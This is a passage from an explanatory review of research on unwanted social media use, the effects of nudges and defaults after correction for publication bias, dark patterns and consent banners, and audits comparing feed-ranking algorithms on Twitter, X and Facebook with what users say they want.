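Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) still put the unwanted share of use at about a third in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution. They estimate that this use costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. The cost is only 22 cents per person per day because people valued much of their time on these apps about as much as the alternatives. They say overuse does not mean that social media harms its users overall, and cite estimates that a single platform can be worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to Americans. They also note that short videos have spread widely since 2020, so the share may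 have changed.

### Objections to the estimate

People may misreport how much they would like to use their phones. At the start of the experiment, 42% said they used their phones the right amount and almost everyone else said too much. Those who said too much wanted to cut down by an average of 34%, though some may have given the answer they thought they should. The 31% figure comes from recorded use, so it doesn't depend directly on these answers. However, the surveys asked people what limits they would like and then encouraged them to set those limits, so some may have set them to please the researchers. That would not easily explain why the limits still reduced use six weeks after the last survey, but Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had less effect without the surveys' guidance.

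Paid volunteers may also differ from other users. The advertisements reached about 3.3 million people, and fewer than 1% clicked. The final group was younger, more educated and more female than American adults. When the researchers adjusted for these differences, the estimate rose. They could not adjust for traits they did not record, such as an unusual willingness to let a research app close Instagram. But they also excluded people who already used an app to limit their phone use, who may well have had worse self-control problems than most.

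A more difficult objection is that limits can block use that people want. Someone who sets a 30-minute limit on Facebook may reach it while arranging a funeral. Users could extend most limits, and often did. If strictly enforced, the limits would have cut participants' earlier use by 53 minutes a day, more than twice the actual reduction. If people extended their limits for good reasons, the limits were too strict and probably blocked some wanted use as well. If they gave in to temptation, the tool solved only part of the problem and the estimate is too low. In later work, the economists are comparing the different waiting times, since a short delay may let a temptation pass without blocking someone who needs the app.

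About 12 of the 22 minutes saved moved to other apps on the same phone, so total screen time fell by much less than 22 minutes. This shift does not show that people wanted the minutes they cut, because they may have preferred the other apps.

### Paying people to leave a platform

If much of people's use is unwanted, they might feel better without it. The payment in *Digital Addiction* raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 SD, mainly through better concentration and less distraction. The limits raised it by 0.04 SD, which could be due to chance.

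*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger trials, run before the 2020 US election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered about a quarter of each group $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest $25 to deactivate them for only the first week. The trials therefore measure the effect of five extra weeks away. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

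Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, enough to move a typical user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, but this effect was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the many outcomes tested. The estimate was larger for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Seven earlier, smaller trials found an average improvement of 0.11 SD. For comparison, psychological treatments such as mindfulness training improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD.

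These effects may be small because people who left one platform mostly moved to another app. Those who left Facebook used it 37 minutes a day less, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram used it 20 minutes less and showed no clear reduction in total use. The trials therefore mostly compare Facebook and Instagram with other apps, and provide little evidence about the effect of spending the time offline.

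Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, and it included only people willing to leave the platforms for $25 a week. It probably left out those who would have missed the platforms most, and they might have felt worse after leaving.

Time away can also reduce later use. In a trial published in 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Several weeks after returning, participants reported using its mobile app about a fifth less than the comparison group. This matches the lasting effect of the payment in *Digital Addiction*, though participants may also have used the app less because they found they enjoyed life without Facebook more than they had expected.

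### Wanting a platform to disappear for everyone

All these trials removed individuals from a platform while most of their friends stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students about both leaving alone and leaving together. TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and Instagram users wanted $47. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 to have everyone leave for four weeks, and Instagram users $6. By this measure, the platform had negative value for 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users.

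These answers seem contradictory only if being the one person without TikTok is the same as living on a campus without TikTok. If a campus without the platform counts as zero, the average answers imply these values for four weeks:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses it, including the student | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except the student | −$79 | −$53 |
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |

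Quitting TikTok while others stayed would take the average user from −$24 to −$79, so staying is the sensible choice, and it would take a $55 payment to compensate them for quitting. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, in which people use a product because others use it, although they would be better off if nobody did.

Even a student with perfect self-control could be caught in this trap. Setting a time limit would not help, because the student would miss out while everyone else kept using the app. Someone whose only problem was weak self-control should be glad to quit without the others, especially if offered a payment that depended on staying away, but only 8% of TikTok users and 14% of Instagram users would quit without being paid. Even if the researchers had offered other students money to quit too, TikTok users would still have wanted $39. An agreement to quit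 together might therefore fail because people would try to stay on while others left.

Weak will still explains some of the use. The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. Among Instagram users, 76% mentioned the fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction. Among TikTok users, 40% mentioned the fear of missing out and 33% mentioned addiction. The two problems can also reinforce each other, since each person who uses a platform more than they intended makes it harder for their friends to stay away.

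The size of the trap is uncertain, partly because almost nobody's answer had real consequences. The researchers told students that they would carry out a mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. They never recruited that many, and the survey company's panel included only about 7% of undergraduates at the average college in the sample. However, students in the Instagram survey put the chance of success at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value the platform any more highly. The results also depended on the question. When the researchers asked TikTok users whether they would prefer a world without it, 33% said yes, while 60% gave it a negative value. For Instagram, 57% said yes, but only 46% gave it a negative value.

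Many users refused to take part, including 43% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users. But 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The researchers asked the same questions of people who use navigation apps such as Google Maps. On average, these people wanted money to give up the apps even if everyone else did too. The negative values for social media are therefore unlikely to come just from the wording or from a general dislike of technology.

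A company can profit from such a trap by making life harder for people who stay away, without improving its product. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Product market traps in social media* that regulators should pay particular attention to features that increase the fear of missing out.

### Autoplay and ranking

Other researchers have tested individual features, such as autoplay, which starts the next episode unless the viewer stops it. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested 76 American Netflix users and found that switching autoplay off significantly reduced key measures of viewing. The group was small, and the result does not show whether people wanted the viewing they lost. Someone who stops after two episodes may be relieved, or may have wanted a third but not made the effort to start it.

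In a 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to tell these cases apart. They call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and engaging if people would want to allow themselves more of it. An autoplay experiment could therefore end by asking participants to choose their setting for the following month, perhaps with a small payment at stake.

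The 31% estimate doesn't measure the effect of a ranking algorithm. Allcott and colleagues didn't change anyone's feed, and 44 of the 153 minutes in their measure of social media use were spent in web browsers. Unwanted use can come from messages, boredom or a chronological feed, and a ranking algorithm can add minutes that people are glad to have. Researchers could test whether ranking adds to unwanted use by giving a time-limit tool to people with ranked feeds and to people with chronological ones. A larger reduction in the ranked group would suggest that it does.

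To isolate even the effect of ranking on time spent, researchers have to keep everything else the same. *WatchLens* (2026) built a video site with 1,000 popular short videos and changed only the rule for choosing recommendations on the viewing page. A rule based on similarity led people to watch more videos and increased total viewing time per session, which had the largest relative increase.

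## Experiments on defaults, framing and interface design

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which they changed the default, wording or layout of a single choice and counted how many people chose differently. Some of these changes have large effects that other teams have reproduced in dozens of countries. Others appear to have almost no effect once we account for unpublished studies that found none.

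### Defaults

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 58 comparisons, covering 73,675 people. In each comparison, one group had to opt in to something and the other had to opt out of it. Opt-out defaults raised uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, and by an average of 27 percentage points in the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome. At that average, if 40% of people would tick an empty box, about 67% would leave a ticked one alone.

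Jachimowicz and colleagues consider three reasons people may keep a default. They may take it as advice, feel that they already have the option and would be giving it up, or want to avoid the effort of changing it. Defaults had larger effects in studies where one of the first two reasons applied. Their effects were also larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. If people take defaults as advice, a customer who sees a pre-ticked box may be trusting a company that profits when the box stays ticked.

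The results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear increase, 10 showed no clear effect and 2 showed a clear decrease. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White (2021) points out that the subject of the choice and the other features Jachimowicz and colleagues recorded accounted for only 6.7% of this variation. White also cites defaults that failed in vaccination, organ donation and personal finance.

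### Why the average nudge nearly vanishes

In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled more than 200 studies, with over 2 million participants, on a wide range of nudges, from reminders to nutrition labels. They found an average effect of 0.45 SD, which they later revised to 0.43. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which often means that unsuccessful small studies are missing from the analysis.

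Suppose a nudge raises an outcome by 0.1 SD and many teams test it. A trial with 50 people in each group has a *standard error*, the typical size of its chance error, of about 0.2 SD, so its result is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 0.39 SD. About 7% of such trials will exceed that by luck, and their results will average 0.48 SD, nearly five times the true effect. A trial with 5,000 people in each group has a standard error of 0.02 SD, so its result will nearly always be significant and close to 0.10 SD. If journals print only significant results, the small trials they publish will show much larger effects than the large trials, even though the true effect is the same.

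One way to correct for this *publication bias* is to fit a line through the published results and extend it to a standard error of zero, as if somebody had run a trial of unlimited size:

effect = a + b × standard error

In the example, the slope b is 2.1 and the corrected effect a is 0.06, so the method overcorrects slightly. Replacing the standard error with its square gives 0.096, which is close to the true effect. A *selection model* instead estimates how much less likely a nonsignificant result is to be published. If only one in ten nonsignificant results is published, each published one represents about ten trials.

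In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) fitted many models of both kinds and gave the most weight to those that best predicted the data. The slope in the nudge studies was 2.10, nearly the same as in the invented example, and they classify it as severe. The table gives their estimates in SDs.

| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Plausible range after correction |
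|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Information, such as comparisons with neighbours' energy use | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |

The finding of "no evidence" for nudges overall does not show that they have no effect, because the data were about as likely if the average effect was zero as if it was not. For information nudges, the data were 34 times more likely if the average effect was zero. The evidence for structure nudges was inconclusive, but it favoured an effect by about 3 to 1 when Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study.

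The average effect across all nudges can fall almost to zero even if defaults work, because it mixes defaults with many weaker techniques. Jachimowicz and colleagues also checked for missing studies of defaults and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. They warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also reports a corrected average near zero but names defaults as an exception. Maier and colleagues did not analyse defaults separately, so the estimate of 0.68 SD for defaults may still be too high.

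Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the correction. The models assume that the true effects of different nudges follow a bell curve. In Maier and colleagues' model, the curve has an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.3, so about 30% of nudges would help by more than 0.2 SD and about 21% would backfire by more than that. Yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. Under this model, negative results are scarce because researchers left them unpublished. The published results also fit another explanation, that few nudges backfire, most do very little and some do a lot.

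This is a fair criticism of the near-zero average, but the alternative figures don't support the original average. Replication Index calculates that the nudges with positive effects in this model average 0.26 SD. The positive half of a bell curve with the same spread, centred on zero, would average 0.24, so this figure can't show that nudges usually work. A method that doesn't assume a bell curve gives 0.37 for the positive results, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.60. That figure still leaves out the nudges that failed, and someone planning a new nudge doesn't know whether it will fail.

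A single study's effect size can also be misleading. The largest effect in the collection, 3.08 SD, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Customers who cleared their plates all had the same score for the main dish, so the standard deviation was very small and the effect in SDs was very large. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8 SD. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, argues that averages across such different studies are often meaningless.

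Later work has mostly found small average effects too. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt et al., 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other attempts to change behaviour. The average effect was 0.17 SD before correction and 0.06 SD after, with substantial unexplained variation. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov et al., 2026) examined climate interventions that offer no financial incentive, and again found no evidence of an average effect after correction.

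### Trials that nobody could leave out

Researchers who can obtain every trial an organisation ran don't have to estimate how many failures went unpublished. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, did this with two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. Their 126 trials covered 23 million people and mostly tested changes to letters and emails, such as a postcard encouraging people to repair their homes. Nudges raised uptake by an average of 8.7 percentage points in 26 trials from academic journals, and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

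In the final version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. A typical nudge in the journals was tested on 484 people, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. Among the journal papers, those whose best result just reached significance outnumbered those that just missed it by more than four to one. In the 2020 version, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial without a significant result had only about a one-in-ten chance of publication, and that correcting for this would put the journals' average at 3.2 points. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges themselves, since academics more often approached people in person.

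The 1.4-point estimate does not apply to defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded the only trial that changed one. They explain that government agencies can rarely change defaults. Companies, however, can easily change the defaults on their own sign-up pages.

### Framing

In the disease problem, people choose differently depending on whether a programme "saves 200" or lets "400 die", and this effect has replicated well. *Investigating variation in replicability* (2014) repeated the problem with 36 groups totalling more than 6,000 people. The effect was 0.60 SD, about half the original 1.13, but varied little between groups. *To save or lose?* (Im and Chen, 2022) analysed a version answered by 102,830 people in 49 countries and found the effect in every country. Its average size was equivalent to 65% of people choosing the certain option under one wording and 35% under the other.

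Answers to questions about money are similarly stable. Most people prefer a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer an 80% chance of losing $4,000 to a guaranteed loss of $3,000. According to IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020), a study of more than 4,000 people in 19 countries reproduced Kahneman and Tversky's results on 16 of 17 such questions.

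The usual wording of the disease problem is incomplete, because "200 people will be saved" leaves readers to work out what happens to the other 400. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested whether this explains the framing effect, using 1,697 people who closely matched the American population. Mismatched descriptions accounted for part of the effect, but some effect remained among the 477 people who chose between fully described options.

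Framing a message as a gain or a loss has a much smaller effect when people aren't deciding whether to take a gamble. In *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety*, Dorison and colleagues (2022) showed 15,929 people in 84 countries the same health advice, introduced by either "There is so much to gain" or "There is so much to lose", or a close variant. The loss version changed people's intentions to follow the advice by 0.03 SD, which could be due to chance, but raised their anxiety by 0.25 SD. Intentions had little room to rise because most people already planned to follow the advice, but attitudes to pandemic policies, which had plenty of room to change, also barely moved.

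A shop's warning not to miss out is more like the pandemic message than the disease problem, so it may make customers anxious without making them buy.

### Interfaces that work against the user

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested designs meant to get people to accept something they probably don't want. They told American survey participants that they had been enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, which would be free at first and then charge a monthly fee. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, but nobody paid anything, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

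The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the first screen offered a recommended "accept" button and a button for other options, so refusing took longer. The aggressive version added more screens, which people could not leave until a timer ran out, and a confusingly worded question. Strahilevitz (2022) gives the results in slides for California's privacy regulator:

| Version | Accepted | Accepted, counting people who quit the study as refusals |
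|---|---|---|
| No dark pattern | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The right-hand column is the safer comparison, because the people most annoyed by the aggressive version were probably the most likely to quit. Even in that column, the acceptance rate for the aggressive version was more than three times the control group's. If roughly 11% of people wanted the plan, then the design caused more than half of the acceptances in the mild version and about 70% in the aggressive one.

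In a 2021 paper, Luguri and Strahilevitz varied the monthly price and found that a higher price did not reduce acceptance when they used dark patterns. People with more to lose were apparently no better at avoiding them, which is a reason to doubt the claim by some critics of regulators that motivated consumers can protect themselves. However, participants in a paid survey want to finish quickly, and someone who later saw the charge on a bank statement could cancel. *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, by Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, examines the critics' claim.

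Luguri and Strahilevitz ran a second, larger experiment to compare individual techniques. Hiding important information, asking trick questions and making it laborious to refuse were particularly effective. Telling people to act now did not increase acceptance, which fits the weak results for loss-framed health messages. In the first experiment, less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version. Only the aggressive version made people angry, so a company may gain more from the mild one.

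### Cookie-consent banners

In 2019 Christine Utz and colleagues published three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, who had not volunteered for a survey. The researchers varied the position, choices and wording of the site's consent notice. Visitors were more likely to respond when the notice was at the lower left of the screen. More of them accepted tracking when they could only answer yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Ticking the boxes in advance had a large effect. When the boxes started empty, only about 0.1% of visitors allowed everything.

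Many visitors ignore these notices and so leave the box as they found it, whether empty or ticked. The other 99.9% therefore did not necessarily object to tracking. The experiment shows that consent collected this way depends heavily on the design, so it is poor evidence of what visitors want.

A smaller experiment, reported by Midas Nouwens and colleagues in 2020, isolated the effect of the refusal button. Forty people installed a browser extension that showed them different consent pop-ups as they browsed. Removing the button for refusing everything from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, although people could still refuse with more clicks. Showing detailed options on the first screen lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. Whether the pop-up blocked the page or sat at its edge made no clear difference. With so few participants, the sizes of the effects are less certain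 than their direction, which matches Luguri and Strahilevitz's larger experiments.

### Position in a ranked list

The top result in a ranked list is a kind of default too, because most people start there. Clicks alone can't show how much position matters, since a good search engine also puts the best results first. Researchers have to change the order to separate the effect of position from the effect of quality.

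In a small study published in 2007, Bing Pan and colleagues secretly reversed the order of Google results for some students and tracked their eye movements. The students still favoured the results at the top, although Google had ranked these as the least relevant. They seem to have treated position as a sign of quality.

In 2018 the marketing researcher Raluca Ursu analysed searches on the travel site Expedia, which had shown some visitors hotels in random order. A higher position made people more likely to click on a hotel, but among the hotels they had clicked on, position had no effect on which one they booked. Once travellers could see a hotel's details, they no longer relied on the ranking, so it could affect bookings only by changing which hotels they clicked on.

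Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether biased rankings could also influence voters. In experiments published in 2015, undecided participants researched two candidates on a mock search engine that put pages favouring one of them first. In the main online experiment, Americans read about an Australian election, and the number who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 37.1%. Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017 and found a rise of 39.0%.

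These percentages are increases relative to a candidate's initial support. If 50 of 100 people favoured the candidate at first, a 39% rise would bring that to about 70, a gain of about 20 percentage points. This is a large effect for a few minutes of reading, but the participants knew little about the candidates, had no other source and answered immediately. A trial with undecided voters during India's 2014 national election found a smaller shift. The result therefore applies more to obscure candidates and unfamiliar subjects than to a presidential race.

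In the 2017 experiments, warning people that the ranking was biased reduced the shift from 39.0% to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. The shift disappeared only when the ranking alternated between pages favouring each candidate. People who know a ranking is biased apparently find it hard to make up for the pages they didn't read.

### Recommendations that change ratings

Many services also display a prediction, such as "98% match", that may influence how much people like an item, or at least how they rate it. In 2003 Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate films. Some saw a false prediction that was higher or lower than their original rating, and their new ratings moved towards it.

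*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025) examined whether trust strengthens this pull. Thirty people sorted songs into ones they liked and ones they disliked, then heard ten-second excerpts, each preceded by a system's prediction of whether they would like it. One system was right 80% of the time, another 50% and a third 20%. Participants were not told these figures, but within ten songs they trusted the more accurate systems more.

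A "dislike" prediction lowered the ratings of songs people liked by 0.78 points on a scale from 1 to 9, and a "like" prediction raised the ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55 points. The system's accuracy made no difference in the main analysis. But when Cheung and colleagues compared ratings of the same song, "dislike" predictions from the 80% system lowered them by a quarter of a point more than those from the 20% system. The effect of "like" predictions did not differ between the two systems.

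The predictions clearly had an effect, but the evidence about trust is tentative because it comes from 30 people and appeared only in the second analysis. The ratings also don't show whether people enjoyed the songs less or merely hesitated to contradict the system, or whether any change lasted.

Even a temporary effect of predictions on users' ratings could distort a system that learns from those ratings. If the system predicts four stars and the user gives four instead of three because of the prediction, the system records the prediction as correct, which reinforces the error.

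### Where design matters most

Defaults, hidden refusal buttons and rankings affect people who do nothing further, while a letter from a government agency works only if the recipient acts on it. This probably explains part of the gap between the 27-point effect of defaults and the 1.4-point effect of the nudge units' interventions, although publication bias may have inflated the larger figure.

*The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had more influence on people who had little time to decide. When people had more time, the default option had a trivial advantage or none. This may help explain why defaults can fail in medical and financial decisions but still work on a consent banner that someone wants to dismiss.

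*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of research on self-regulation, cites evidence that nudges work better when people already wanted the option, but that it makes no difference whether people decide automatically or deliberately, or whether they know about the nudge. If so, an ordinary nudge mostly affects people who were already inclined to agree, and telling users about it will not protect them. Hiding the refusal button can also work on people who were not inclined to agree.

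The framing effect in the disease problem is the most consistent of these effects across countries, but few screens present a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with known odds. Defaults are far more common and usually have a large effect, though its size is hard to predict for any particular page. A company can measure it by testing, and DellaVigna and Linos note that an organisation that tries several versions can adopt the most successful one. The average effect of a nudge may therefore understate what a website with millions of visitors can achieve.

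## Audits that compare what feeds show with what users say they want

Social media companies rank the posts in each user's feed whenever the user opens the app. Outside researchers usually can't change the ranking on a live platform, but they can *audit* it. They record the posts that the algorithm picked for a user and a baseline, such as the user's chronological feed at the same time, then ask the user about both. Because each person judges both sets of posts, differences in taste between people can't explain the result.

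### Twitter's choices, tweet by tweet

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in this way in February 2023. Their 806 participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them, and hid the page so they couldn't read the tweets before rating them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They also judged how far each political tweet leaned left or right and whether it expressed hostility towards the other side.

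The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in SDs.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's picks were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 SD each. They left readers with a worse opinion of their political opponents, by 0.17 SD, and a slightly better one of their own side, by 0.08 SD. Readers felt more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness and anger. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to leave people happier but less angry, since companies test whether a ranking brings users back.

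The two feeds look more alike in percentages than in standard deviations. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38%. Political tweets were often angry even when they came from accounts that people had chosen to follow.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people stayed longer with the ranked feed. Yet participants in the audit by Milli and colleagues wanted its tweets only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, and they wanted its political tweets less. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm served revealed preferences but not stated ones, particularly in politics. General weariness with politics can't explain the lower ratings for the ranked feed's political tweets, because it would have lowered the ratings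 of political tweets in both feeds. But the difference was small, at 0.18 SD, and the answers don't show what people disliked about the tweets.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% versus 43%). They might also have misread the tone of tweets from the other side, but the results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets instead.

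### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues then used the participants' answers to build a third feed. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. Its tweets expressed less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship than those in the algorithm's feed, and they made readers happier.

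The drawback was that the new feed showed people fewer tweets from their political opponents. These made up 16% of political tweets in the algorithm's feed and 11% in the chronological feed. Almost all of the fall in partisanship in the new feed came from removing opponents' tweets. The new feed also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the algorithm's feed, but about as much towards the other side. The study detected no improvement in readers' opinions of the two sides compared with the algorithm's feed.

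This drawback may be avoidable. The new feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen for engagement, so it may have had few polite tweets from the other side to show. A three-point score also produces many ties, and when Milli and colleagues broke them in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more from their own side. A platform could choose from thousands of posts, but it would rarely have asked the user about any of them.

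### Values that the feed amplifies

Asking users about every tweet is slow, and their answers may depend on their mood. A second audit asked about their general values instead. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. Participants reported how much each of 19 basic human values mattered to them, using a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that includes tradition, achievement and caring. A language model labelled which of these values the posts in their feeds expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach "For You", X's ranked feed.

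They compared these results with each person's own values using a *rank correlation*, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The values common in posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.302 with the user's own, while the values the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.150. People therefore followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts that fitted those values less well.

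The two parties differed considerably:

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values users thought it amplified | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

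For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero in both studies and changed sign between them. The finding that X's feed works against its users' values therefore applies mainly to Democrats, and even for them the correlation is weak. Both groups thought the feed matched their values better than it did.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are the cause. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but Democrats' replies went slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. Because X gives replies so much weight, Democrats who reply to posts they object to may be shown more of them, and then reply to those too. In announcing the study, Stanford HAI said that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper found this only for replies, and only among Democrats.

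The evidence about replies is limited because it comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people over 24 hours, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test with more data. X's former head of product also blamed the weight on replies for the spread of ragebait, which independently supports the explanation.

The gap between the parties could also arise without any replies. The algorithm amplified posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and nature. A feed that favoured conservative posts for some other reason would probably match Republicans' values better too, and Epstein and colleagues note that earlier studies also found that Twitter amplified conservative content. The estimates of amplification pool posts from all participants, so they are better evidence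 of the algorithm's general tendency than of how it treats a particular user. They also leave out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

### Quick choices and slow ones

If the trouble comes from learning from reactions, algorithms should do worse when the reactions are more impulsive. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this with prejudice, which tends to be stronger in snap decisions than in considered ones. In their model, a user would get value u from a post and engages with it with probability

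1 / (1 + e^(−u(1−b)))

Here b is the user's bias against posts by members of another group, such as another race or religion. It is zero for posts from the user's own group, and for posts from the other group it is larger when the user is in a hurry. Suppose u is 1 for two posts, one from each group. The user engages with the own-group post 73% of the time. The user engages with the other post 71% of the time if b is 0.1 when there is time to think, and 65% of the time if b is 0.4 in a hurry.

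Ranking can magnify even the 2-point gap, because an algorithm that sorts posts by these probabilities will put every own-group post above every equally good post from the other group, just as it would with an 8-point gap.

Agan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 981 people each chose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. The researchers randomly gave each recommendation a name that suggested the stranger's race and gender. Some participants had 5 minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a clock counting in minutes. Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the stranger seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried participants.

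The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same new users. The algorithm trained on hurried choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than other recommendations on average, compared with about 1 place higher for the one trained on unhurried choices.

It is uncertain whether hurry affected the choices themselves, because the 1.7-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, judging by their significance levels. A second experiment with 753 white men found a bias of only 0.5 points in the hurried group and 0.8 in the unhurried one, neither clearly different from zero. The algorithms trained on these choices still ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 places for the hurried group and 1.9 for the unhurried one. Agan and colleagues infer from this that an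 algorithm can reveal and enlarge a bias too small to detect in the raw choices. But an algorithm will also learn a gap that arose by chance in its training data and apply it consistently to new users, so the second experiment is better evidence of magnification than of an effect of hurry. Agan (2025) registered a further test of the idea as *Automating Automaticity: Online Lab Experiments*.

Agan and colleagues also audited two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users reported thinking harder about those decisions. In the American audit, 662 users shared their screens over a video call and rated posts by people, drawn from the first 60 posts in their feed, on a scale from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". An interviewer noted the apparent race of each post's author.

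News Feed gave higher positions to posts that users wanted more. But among posts that users wanted equally, it ranked those by friends of another race lower. Posts from a user's own group in the least-wanted quarter appeared nearly as high as posts from other groups in the next quarter up. The researchers found no such bias in the friend suggestions. They found the same pattern in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

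Participants might have overstated their interest in posts from other groups to avoid seeming prejudiced, but when the researchers asked 50 of them what the study was about, none mentioned race. The comparison between the two algorithms is less reliable, because they differ in much more than how quickly people decide when using them. For the friend suggestions, the researchers also asked how familiar each suggested person was, which is a different question from whether the user wanted to add them.

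Ranking by stated preferences would have shown Facebook users more posts from people of other races and religions, but in the Twitter audit it showed users fewer posts from the other party. Milli and colleagues suggest that people favour their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse. If so, a feed that perfectly followed its users' considered wishes could still be one-sided.

### Feeds ranked by chosen values

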